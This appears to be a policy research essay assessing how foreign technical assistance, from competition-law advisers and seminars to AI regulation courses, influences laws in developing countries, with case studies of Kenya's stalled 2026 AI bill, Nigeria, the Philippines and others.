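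Governments also adopted competition laws quickly and with a lot of foreign help. In the early 1990s about two dozen countries had these laws and agencies to enforce them. By 2009 well over 100 did, according to *Charting the Future Course of International Technical Assistance* (2009), a report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice (DOJ). The two agencies enforce American competition law, and by then they had run more than 400 missions to help over 50 countries. The European Union, the World Bank and others ran their own programmes.

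### A survey of 37 agencies

Between November 2004 and March 2005, the International Competition Network, an association of competition authorities, surveyed 37 agencies that had received assistance and tried to find out which kinds had worked. Its interviewers spoke to agency heads and to staff who had taken part in particular projects, using questionnaires with more than 1,000 questions in all. Its report *Assessing Technical Assistance for Competition Policy* (2005) gives the first results.

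Many agencies had powers they weren't using. Of the 29 that reported their workload, 18 opened no cartel investigation in 2003. About a third could impose criminal penalties on individuals, but none did so in 2002 or 2003. Seven agencies imposed fines in 2003 and collected nothing, although in some countries collection is the finance ministry's job. These figures don't prove that training failed, since some countries may have had few cartels to find. The survey also lacked a comparison group, because almost every new agency had received foreign help.

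Staff from 12 of 34 projects said their agency could now bring types of cases it couldn't have brought without the project, and staff from another project said their agency could work in a new sector. All but seven of these projects combined several kinds of help, so it is hard to credit any one kind.

The interviewers also asked people to rate each kind of help from 1 to 7 for its effect on the agency.

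| Kind of help | Average rating by agency heads | Average rating by project staff |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, such as computers | 6.00 | 4.89 |
| Expert visits to the agency | 5.90 | 5.35 |
| Study visits abroad | 5.83 | 5.93 |
| Seminars | 5.70 | 5.96 |
| Help with drafting laws | 5.61 | 5.64 |
| Long-term advisers | 5.07 | 5.83 |
| Academic studies of the economy | 4.38 | 5.72 |

The table favours courses over advisers, but it is weak evidence that courses work better. Among agency heads, the gap between seminars and advisers wasn't statistically significant. The heads also rated computers above every kind of teaching, which suggests that their ratings partly reflected how glad they were to receive something.

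The recipients were rating help they might want again, and no respondent gave a project's overall quality or impact either of the two lowest scores. Donors had supplied much of the list from which the network chose projects, and they would tend to remember their successes. Four of the nine interviewers worked for the FTC, one of the main providers, although none had worked on the project under discussion. The legal scholar Salil Mehra warned in *Building Antitrust Agency Capacity in Context* (2009) that donors and recipients may each say what they think the other wants to hear.

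About a third of respondents also put a project's overall quality in a different band (low, medium or high) from its effect on their agency's work. An AI course could therefore get excellent feedback and still do little for the ministries that sent people.

### Resident advisers and short visits

In *Exporting Knowledge Through Technical Assistance and Capacity Building* (2010), the legal scholar Daniel Sokol and the economist Kyle Stiegert used the survey to study two kinds of help. A long-term adviser is an outside expert who works inside the recipient agency for more than three months. A short-term intervention is an expert's visit of less than a month, for example to help staff plan an investigation.

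Long-term advisers were better than short visits at preparing agencies for work they couldn't have done before and at helping them confront cartels, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the study in Lambert (2008), *Evaluating "Long Term Advisors" and "Short Term Interventions"*. Lawyers did better on short visits and economists as long-term advisers. Mehra's explanation is that a lawyer can help with one case in a week, while an economist teaches a method that staff can apply to many problems. The evidence is thin. The network had only 11 completed questionnaires on advisers and 11 on short visits when it published its first results, though it planned to collect more.

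American officials reached the same conclusion from experience. In the FTC's *U.S. Federal Trade Commission's and Department of Justice's Experience With Technical Assistance* (2008), staff who had run programmes since 1991 judged resident advisers the most effective form of help for agencies that had begun work. These advisers usually stayed six months to a year and commented on the local staff's investigations but didn't conduct them.

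The FTC staff gave two main reasons. Officials may not admit to a stranger what they don't know, so an adviser needs time to earn their trust. Officials also learn best when they are stuck on a real problem, which the paper calls "the teachable moment". An official who has to decide this week whether a set of emails proves price-fixing will listen closely to someone who has handled 20 such cases, but she may have closed the case by the time she attends a seminar on the subject.

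Interactive workshops ranked second in the same paper. Participants receive an invented complaint, plan an investigation, request documents and interview mock witnesses, with short lectures in between. An AI course could similarly give trainees a hospital's report that a chatbot recommended the wrong dose, and ask them to work out what to demand from the supplier.

Advisers cost much more than courses, and Mehra pointed out that the research had not compared the two on value for money. The following comparison uses invented figures. If a resident adviser costs $300,000 a year and a course place in Geneva costs $6,000, a year of the adviser's time costs as much as 50 places. In the earlier worked example, each trainee had a 0.54 percent chance of producing an enforced rule, so 50 trainees would produce about 0.27 enforced rules. To match them, the adviser would have to raise one country's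 chance of an enforced rule by 27 percentage points. That seems possible in a ministry that is already drafting a law, and unlikely in one that isn't.

### What the seminars achieved

The survey counted seminars separately from short visits, and seminars are much closer to an AI course. Its comparison of advisers with short visits is therefore not quite a comparison of advisers with courses. The 22 seminars lasted 5.77 days on average, almost the same as the week in Geneva, and had an average of nine speakers. Fifteen belonged to a series, and belonging to a series was significantly related to the ratings of a seminar's effect on the agency.

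The seminars provide rare evidence on the contacts that courses create. Of 18 respondents, 78 percent said that someone from their agency later contacted another participant for advice on enforcement. Just over half of those who answered a similar question about policy advice said yes. These answers support the idea that a course can work through the people an official meets there. But contact about enforcement was more common, and an official whose country has no AI regulator won't have enforcement questions to ask.

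The seminars were less successful at reaching colleagues who did not attend. Only 13 of the 22 respondents said their agency used the materials for reference, and about half said it used them to train other staff.

### Powerful agencies and bilateral donors

Sokol and Stiegert also asked why some agencies made better use of advisers and short visits. They modelled three outcomes together: how well each project was prepared, whether it improved the agency's internal work, and whether it helped the agency with its wider mission.

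Agencies absorbed help best when their head had the rank of minister or higher and when they could choose which cases to pursue (prosecutorial discretion). Sokol and Stiegert interpret both features as signs of an agency's power within its own government. For example, if an adviser teaches staff how to prove that the national cement company is overcharging, a director who reports to the industry minister may have to drop the case, while a director who sits in cabinet can defend it. An agency that must answer every complaint may never get to the case.

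Selection could also explain this finding, since a government that gives its competition agency a powerful head probably wants the law enforced anyway. Sokol and Stiegert nevertheless advised donors to adapt their help to weaker agencies and to push for those agencies to have more authority. Training courses can do little to increase an agency's authority, because trainees don't decide how much power its head has.

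Help from a single foreign government did much more to advance an agency's mission than help from international bodies. Sokol and Stiegert offered two possible reasons but could not confirm either. Single governments may have understood the recipient's politics better, or they may have done better because they sent people from working competition agencies. The second reason fits the survey, in which staff rated a current job in a competition agency as the most important quality in a provider, at 6.5 out of 7. Nationality came last, at 2.5.

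If this applies to AI, an official from a foreign AI regulator should be a better teacher than a UN consultant. But there are few such officials, and hardly any have years of experience with cases, since even the EU AI Act's enforcement framework is only a few months old. Course organisers might do better to invite people who have investigated medical devices or data breaches.

### Why trained agencies still struggled

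Lack of skill was only one of the problems that new agencies faced. In *The Causes of Competition Agency Ineffectiveness in Developing Countries*, Rodriguez and Menon (2016) argued that agencies there prepare for the wrong kind of cartel. Foreign training concentrates on secret cartels between private firms, which they considered rare in poorer countries. The usual cartel there may be a trade association or family business group with old ties to ministers. It has the support of the state, which an agency can't overcome with subpoenas.

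Rodriguez and Menon also argued that agencies have too many duties and contradictory goals, and that governments often passed competition laws to join an international body or get a loan. They are sceptics who want poorer countries to enforce competition law less, and their claim that private cartels are rare is hard to check because cartels operate in secret. Their point about overloaded agencies is easier to accept because the FTC's staff, who favour enforcement, also warned that a badly designed merger law can leave a new agency with so many notifications that it has no time for cartels.

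Similarly, the AI systems that harm people in Malawi might well be ones that government ministries bought, and a junior regulator would then have to investigate her own government.

Agencies also lose the benefit of a course when trained staff leave. Agencies in the survey lost about 9 percent of their professional staff in 2003. At that rate, 76 percent of trainees would still be at the agency after three years, and 63 percent after five. One agency lost 38 percent in one year, and if that rate continued, fewer than a quarter of its trainees would remain after three years. FTC staff said that building knowledge that survives turnover was as great a challenge as teaching individuals.

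### The transplant effect

How a law arrives can also affect whether anyone uses it. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, compared the effectiveness of legal institutions ("legality") in 49 countries. They found that the way a country had first received foreign law mattered more than which legal family the law came from, such as the English or the French. Institutions worked better in countries that had developed their own law, adapted foreign law to local conditions, or had a population already familiar with the law's basic principles. They worked worse in countries that had received foreign law without any of these advantages. This "transplant effect" also had a strong indirect effect on economic development.

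A plausible explanation is that laws need people who use them. Malawi's incident-reporting clause would depend on a hospital manager who knows she has to report, a lawyer who tells clients about the duty, and a judge who understands why the deadline matters. If the clause were copied word for word from Brussels and nobody in Malawi discussed it, none of these people would have a reason to learn about it. This problem differs from isomorphic mimicry because the clause might be well drafted and the ministry might sincerely want it to work.

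The study covers whole legal systems, so it can't show how well a single clause would work. Countries that adapted foreign law may also have started with more capable lawyers and officials, who could have made the institutions work whatever the source of the law. Still, the finding supports courses that teach officials to adapt a rule over those that supply a model text.

A comparison of India and Pakistan suggests the same about competition law. In *The role of competition culture and policies* (2020), the FTC lawyer Timothy Hughes cited Amber Darr's research comparing the two countries' laws. India spent time explaining and debating its law before passing it, while Pakistan did not, and India's law was more successful. The countries may differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

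### Ministries with no AI regulator

These findings are discouraging for a five-day AI course whose trainees come from ministries with no AI regulator. The Malawian official would return from Geneva with no cases to apply her knowledge to, and might not get one for years. She would have no powerful agency head to back her and no colleagues doing the same work. She would be the only person in the chain of users who had heard the arguments for the law.

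The International Competition Network's *Findings Related to Technical Assistance for Newer Competition Agencies* (2007) supports a more hopeful reading. The network concluded that seminars, short visits and help with drafting suit new agencies, while resident advisers and study visits suit mature ones. An adviser who arrives too early can overload staff with information, and a study visit can take key people away from setting up the agency. AI courses abroad can also take key people away from their work. If a ministry has two people working on an AI bill and ten weeks to finish it, sending one of them away for a week uses a twentieth of the working time available for the bill.

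This advice drew on statistical studies of the same survey. Nicholson, Sokol and Stiegert (2006), in *Technical Assistance for Law & Economics*, used answers from 38 agencies and found that the effect of help depended on its timing and on the agency's capacity to absorb it. Simon Evenett estimated the effects of different kinds of help separately in ECLAC's *The effectiveness of technical assistance, socio-economic development and the absorptive capacity* (2006). Both studies share the survey's weaknesses, including its reliance on recipients' own judgments.

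The American preference for advisers applies to agencies that are already operating, so it doesn't contradict the network's advice. FTC staff also found short missions effective while a country was still drafting its law. They had advised on more than 50 such laws and kept seeing the same practical mistakes. Some laws let an agency demand documents but set the fine for refusing so low that companies could just pay it. Others had every commissioner's term expire on the same day. A tutor can explain these mistakes in an hour, and an AI bill could easily contain both.

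Hughes describes the best case for training people before an agency exists. In January 2004, only two of the ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, had comprehensive competition laws. The FTC helped organise conferences for all ten, and several governments sent officials from trade departments or research institutes because they had no competition agency. The conferences led to a permanent forum open to ministries as well as agencies.

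In the Philippines, the FTC held workshops and small meetings with legislators, their staff, business groups and consumer groups for years before Congress passed a competition law in 2015. Hughes reports that these sessions changed the text. Family conglomerates had feared that the law would stop them from coordinating their subsidiaries, and the final text addressed that concern. The drafters also kept a presumption that a firm with a large market share is dominant, which most American competition lawyers would have left out, but they let firms rebut it. The Filipino drafters seem to have used the training to improve a rule they wanted, as the learning view predicts.

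Hughes works for the agency whose programme he describes. The FTC also offers help only to countries that have expressed interest, so some of these laws might have passed anyway. The Philippine work involved far more than one course, bringing in legislators, companies and consumer groups. The Philippine law came 11 years after the first ASEAN conferences. At the survey's average turnover rate, a little over a third of the officials trained in 2004 would still have been in their jobs when the law passed. William Kovacic, an FTC commissioner, suggested that a provider may need to work with a country for at least ten years.

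An AI course could start a relationship like this if someone pays for the later years. The FTC and DOJ acknowledged that some countries that would have benefited most from competition training missed out because donors chose where to spend on broader geopolitical grounds. A provider who wants the Geneva week to lead to enforcement could set aside part of the budget to send a resident adviser when Malawi's regulator opens its first case.

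## What AI rules in recipient countries say and where they came from

Few of the countries that send officials on AI courses have an AI regulator yet, so their rules exist mainly as national strategies, guidelines and unfinished bills. Researchers compared many of these texts in 2026, but their studies seldom explain why governments wrote what they did. Finding out whether a course had any influence therefore requires following individual countries' drafts date by date.

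### What the strategies have in common

For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states and territories and found 95 with a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They excluded the strategies they couldn't obtain and 11 that weren't in English, which left 74. They read all 74 to build a list of recurring goals, approaches and principles, then reread each one to mark which of these it contained, and kept the passage that justified each mark.

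| Feature | Strategies that contain it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation. Governments therefore agree far more on the word "ethical" than on how to act on it. Faveri and Bhasin warn that this gap could lead to "ethics washing", in which a government uses ethical language without following through.

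The study can't show whether AI safety norms have spread. Three of its categories mention safety, but they combine it with security, responsibility or ethics, and none covers testing a model before release or reporting incidents. A strategy that promises "safe and responsible AI" would score the same whether its drafters were thinking of biological weapons or biased hiring.

National strategies matched their regional strategy most closely in Africa. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise drew heavily on the African Union's text. The African Union released its strategy in July 2024, so the drafters of Kenya's and Egypt's 2025 strategies could have used it, but Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, too early to draw on it. Earlier national strategies may instead have influenced the regional one, because experts from across the continent contributed to it.

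A comparison of 56 AI strategies counts against the idea that a government's choice of foreign partner determines its whole strategy. If foreign models dominated, the strategies should fall into American, European and Chinese groups. The comparison, described in LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures*, scored each strategy on eight themes, such as ethics, growth and workforce, and grouped them by similarity. It put the United States with Bangladesh and Ethiopia, France and Germany with Malaysia and Mexico, and China with India, Japan and Peru. But it could miss some foreign influence, because a country could copy a Chinese or European clause without changing the balance of themes. China's workshops also began only in 2024, after many governments had published their strategies.

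Malawi appears in a small group, with Finland and Jamaica, whose strategies touch only lightly on all eight themes. But Faveri and Bhasin list Malawi as having no strategy, and its ICT minister was still announcing one in 2026. The two teams may have counted different documents.

### How much of it is law

Strategies are not legally binding, so Schwab and colleagues also examined statutes, guidelines and bills. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the official sources of 20 jurisdictions, recording each relevant provision separately and noting where a completed search found none. Of the 382 provisions they found in 101 documents, 85 were in binding law (the 22 percent mentioned earlier). The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85, and half of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

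Of the 136 provisions on testing, only six are binding. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the detailed findings include an exception, Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. Neither the EU nor South Korea is a recipient government, so either way no recipient government in the sample has such a duty in force.

Governments that borrowed from the EU AI Act mostly took its "high-risk" category. None except South Korea took up its separate rules for general-purpose models. ITU's Delhi course has the same emphasis, but this is weak evidence of the course's influence, because Brazil and Chile had drafted bills with high-risk duties long before 2026. The high-risk rules also suit countries without AI developers, since a regulator can enforce rules on a local hospital more easily than on a company in California.

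Schwab and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their study. They built their categories partly from the EU Act, so their method is better at finding rules that resemble European ones. They also recorded only what documents require, not what happens afterwards. A Japanese expert told them that companies there treat ministry guidance as an order, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores central bank guidance risks its licence.

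Counting laws could miss the quickest effects of training. Financial regulators wrote only five of the 101 documents, but those five contain 15 of the 55 provisions that are enforceable despite not being law. A trained official at Malawi's central bank could probably persuade her governor to ask banks to report AI failures long before a counterpart at the ICT ministry could get a bill through parliament.

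### What Kenya and Nigeria have drafted

Several of the 20 jurisdictions, including Brazil, Chile and India, send officials on foreign courses. Kenya and Nigeria best fit the narrower meaning of a recipient government because they have few specialist staff and little money for regulation. South Africa and Peru are borderline. Kenya scored lowest on the researchers' index of national weight, which includes economic size, defence and computing infrastructure.

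Neither Kenya nor Nigeria has a binding rule on general-purpose AI, but both have ambitious drafts. Kenya's bill would require AI providers to assess serious risks, in some cases before release. Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, from November 2025, would also require providers to carry out assessments and evaluations. In both countries, a regulator would accredit independent AI auditors. Schwab and colleagues trace this arrangement to financial and standards regulation.

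The same paper also lists a duty to report incidents in both bills and in those of Brazil and Chile, but its detailed findings don't support this. They include no reporting duty of any kind for Nigeria or Chile, and for Kenya only a promise in its 2025 strategy to set up a reporting channel. Of the four, only Brazil has drafted a reporting duty for providers.

### Why similar wording doesn't identify a cause

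Common wording is weak evidence that a course influenced a country's strategy, because countries would share it anyway. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance of such influence, and that any strategy the course influenced would contain a principle of ethical AI use. Finding the principle should raise her estimate only from 50 to 52 percent, because 92 percent of strategies have one. An unusual clause is much stronger evidence. If it appears in half of the strategies the course influenced and 2 percent of the others, finding it should raise her estimate to about 96 percent.

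The second figure assumes that a drafter could only come across the clause through the course, which is rarely true. A 15-day reporting deadline in Malawi's bill would be strong evidence that the drafter used the EU Act, since no other jurisdiction in the sample has a binding rule in force that requires AI providers to report serious incidents. But the drafter could have found it in Geneva, on the EU's website, in a consultant's template or in a message from a colleague. Wording can help identify the document a drafter used, but it is much weaker evidence of how the document reached her.

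Governments can also arrive at similar texts independently. Das and Guha measured how alike 16 public lists of government AI systems were by dividing the number of information fields that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.53. Every list named the system and the organisation responsible for it, as any such list would have to. Pairs of lists that governments adopted within two years of each other averaged 0.540, against 0.504 for other pairs, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time. With only 16 lists, the test could easily miss a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that governments were copying whatever was new.

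The most similar pair was Chile and Colombia, at 0.85. Neighbours may copy each other, or they may have similar administrations that need to record the same things. Shared standards could also produce similarities across continents. Radu (2026) compared 25 national strategies in *Charting the AI Landscape* and found that most governments defer to existing international standards. Two ministries that rely on the same standard would use the same terms even if neither had sent anyone on a training course.

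Policies with similar wording can also set different rules. Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's strategy shares some language with the EU AI Act but classifies risks differently. Software that compares texts could report a close match and miss the main change the African drafters made.

Each of the three views of how courses work can explain the main findings of the text studies.

| Finding | If officials learn | If governments copy what looks proper | If pressure or prior choice decides |
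|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all strategies mention ethical AI | The arguments for it are convincing | A strategy without it would look out of date | It costs nothing, so no minister objects |
| Few strategies set human-rights goals or encourage consultation | Officials chose what suited local conditions | Governments copied the headings and left out the demanding parts | Governments included only what they already wanted |
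| Only 22 percent of provisions are binding | Officials are waiting for evidence on what works | Guidelines win approval without enforcement | Investors and trading partners resist strict duties |
| High-risk rules spread further than rules on models | Regulators can reach local users of AI | The high-risk categories are the Act's best-known feature | The United States opposes duties on its developers |

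Deciding between these views requires evidence from outside the texts, such as dated drafts, the reasons officials gave at the time and the timing of trade talks.

### Kenya: a bill that came before the courses

Kenya has the best-documented case, and the order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | Kenya's rules | Training for Kenyan officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Government publishes its AI strategy for 2025–2030 | |
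| 6 February 2026 | High Court issues an order on high-risk AI | |
| 19 February | Senate publishes the AI bill | |
| 2 April | Bill has its first reading | |
| 11–25 April | | Chinese science ministry's course in Shanghai |
| 5 May | Public comments close | |
| 19–22 May | | UNESCO and ITU course in Nairobi |
| 16 October | Press reports that a Senate committee has rejected the bill | |
| 4 December | Press reports that the committee wants a national policy first | |

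Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored the bill, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). An earlier Kenyan bill, from 2023, would have created a professional society for robotics and AI and required practitioners to hold licences. Its principles included public good and human safety. Kenyans were therefore writing AI rules before China held its first workshop in 2024.

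Much of the 2026 bill resembles the EU AI Act, according to NTV Kenya's *Nyamu proposes Bill to regulate AI, with Sh5m fine for offenders*. The bill would have created an AI commissioner to sort systems by risk, audit whether they meet the rules and monitor them once they are on the market. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the bill aimed to align with both the EU Act and Kenya's own strategy.

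Other clauses have a local explanation. The bill would have made harmful deepfakes a crime, with prison terms of up to two years, whereas the EU Act requires labels on them. iAfrica, a technology news site, linked the bill to worries about manipulated material before future elections. It also reported that the High Court's order answered an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. The Senate published the bill 13 days after the order, so drafting had probably begun before the order, but the petition shows that Kenyans were pressing for rules without help from a training course.

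The Nairobi course cannot have shaped the bill as the Senate published it, because the course took place three months after publication and two weeks after public comments closed. Ngugi (2026), a reporter for the Kenyan technology site Techweez, gave 5 May as the deadline for comments, so a Kenyan who came home from Shanghai on 25 April would have had ten days to send one. The bill also provided for regulatory sandboxes, months before trainees in Geneva wrote their sandbox plans. If a sandbox clause appears in another African country's law next year, its drafters may have taken it from Kenya's bill.

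Earlier training could still have influenced the bill. Kenya has offered officials an online course from UNESCO and Oxford University, and someone who took it or attended an earlier workshop abroad may have advised the senator. No known account names the people who wrote the text or any foreign adviser who helped them. The EU paid for the Nairobi course, and the Joint SDG Fund reports that it has also paid to connect 1,300 Kenyan schools to the internet, but neither fact shows that a European official commented on the bill.

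### How the Kenyan bill stalled

According to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, the committee considered the bill's penalties too harsh and its rules too heavy for a young sector. Fines could have reached five million shillings or a percentage of a company's turnover. Ngugi noted that Kenya's AI companies are mostly start-ups that adapt free tools for farming, health and lending and have little money for compliance.

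By December the committee had a second reason to shelve the bill, its view that AI legislation should wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Kenya currently has no dedicated AI law, and its Data Protection Act of 2019 only partly covers automated decisions.

The learning view predicts that some governments will consider a foreign rule and reject it for local reasons, as the committee appears to have done. But no evidence shows that the senators had taken a course, and they could have reached the same conclusion by listening to Kenyan companies. The decision fits the competition explanation equally well, since heavy duties might drive start-ups away. It fits emulation less well, because a government that wanted an AI law mainly for appearances could have passed this one and left it unenforced.

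Chile's bill has also stalled. The government introduced it in 2024, and an expert told Schwab and colleagues that a later version follows the EU Act closely. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed that version at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Chilean officials joined the British workshop in Brasília in March 2026, nearly two years after the bill was introduced. In both countries, drafters produced a text on the European model and domestic opponents stopped it, so neither country needed a week of training in the Act's contents.

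The committee's decision gives Kenya's trained officials a second chance, because ministry officials have much more control over a national policy than over a senator's bill. Cecilia Mutua, who directs data governance at the ICT ministry, took the online course and the one in Nairobi, and told the Joint SDG Fund that the second put the lessons of the first into practice. If the ministry leads the drafting, the policy will be the first major Kenyan text that the Nairobi course could have influenced from the start.

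Researchers could compare the policy with the 2025 strategy, which already promised an incident-reporting channel. If the policy adds a deadline, a named recipient and a penalty, someone has worked out how to make that promise enforceable. The Nairobi outline did not cover that subject, so an improvement would be better evidence of general competence than of direct teaching.

Other influences will reach the ministry at the same time. Kimaiyo, in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, connected the planned policy with a new AI safety report written for policymakers. An official could learn more about dangerous capabilities from that report than she did in Nairobi. Also on 4 December, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*, reported that a government technical committee had proposed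 a defence against AI-enabled attacks. The proposal concerns serious misuse, so it is closer to AI safety than most of the Nairobi syllabus was.

### The Philippines: training while the bills were open

The training in the Philippines took place while legislators were considering AI bills, so it could still affect the text. But APCICT designed its January 2026 course to help officials use AI in their daily work, and a senator's aide could have learned to write better prompts there without forming a new opinion about the bills.

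The British programme in February is a more likely source of changes, because participants examined the bills themselves. It was partly a course and partly drafting help. If a tutor pointed out that two clauses gave the same power to different agencies, and a senator's staff corrected this the following week, the correction would result more from advice on the text than from anything the staff had learned about AI.

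The bills make an unusually good test case. A researcher could compare the versions from before 13 January with the first versions after the February workshop and mark every clause that changed. Changes on the subjects the workshop discussed would suggest that it influenced the bills, particularly if committee minutes showed that a participant proposed them. Changes spread evenly across the bills would look more like ordinary committee work.

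### Nigeria, Rwanda and Egypt

Nigeria's draft AI legislation became more demanding within about two years. The 2023 bill HB.942 dealt with risk only in general terms. The November 2025 bill would give providers assessment and evaluation duties and require a minister to report every year on whether providers comply.

Officials may have learned something between the two bills, but the bills also came from different places. Members of the House of Representatives sponsored the first, while the second came from the communications ministry, which probably has more technical staff. To credit a course with the improvement, a researcher would need to show that the people who wrote the second bill had attended it. Even then, the link could reflect which officials attend such courses rather than what they learn there.

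Rwandan and Ethiopian officials took part in the Shanghai course in April 2026, but Okolo and Raji include both countries among the African countries that had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. The course therefore can't have influenced those documents. If its lectures on steel production and AI smartphones had any effect on policy, the effect should appear in later texts, perhaps as support for industrial uses of AI.

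Egypt's 2025 strategy came after the African Union's, so its drafters could have drawn on it. They planned a research platform linking universities with companies and wanted to supply local laboratories with new technology. Faveri and Bhasin match the laboratory goal to African priorities, but 71 of the 74 strategies support national research, so the match is weak evidence of where Egypt got the idea. Their study records what the strategy contains but not who wrote it. Tracing the idea's source would start with a list of the drafters and their training.

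### Telling advisers from courses

Foreign governments and agencies often provide both training and help with drafting. If some of the development partners who reviewed Gabon's draft AI strategy had also trained Gabonese officials, a reader who found foreign phrases in it could wrongly attribute an adviser's wording to the training. This mistake is easy to make because providers publicise their courses, while advisers' comments usually stay in a ministry's files.

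Contracts and terms of reference would show who was assigned to draft a bill. Where these aren't public, the subjects of the clauses can help. An adviser who works on a whole bill can introduce foreign wording anywhere in it, but a trainee is most likely to bring home wording on subjects that her course covered. The Geneva course covers high-risk systems and sandboxes but barely touches on testing general-purpose models. Suppose 14 of a bill's 20 clauses on subjects that Geneva covers match the EU Act, and so do seven of its ten clauses on other subjects. The match rate is 70 percent in both groups, which suggests that somebody worked from the whole Act. If only two of the ten matched, the course would be a more plausible source.

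Even that pattern would need a comparison with a similar country that sent nobody to Geneva. That country might show the same gap, because course designers choose popular subjects and governments copy popular clauses. If it matched the EU Act on 12 of 20 clauses in the first group and two of ten in the second, its gap would be 40 percentage points, against 50 for the country that sent someone. The course could then explain at most ten of the 50 points, and with so few clauses a difference that size could easily be chance.
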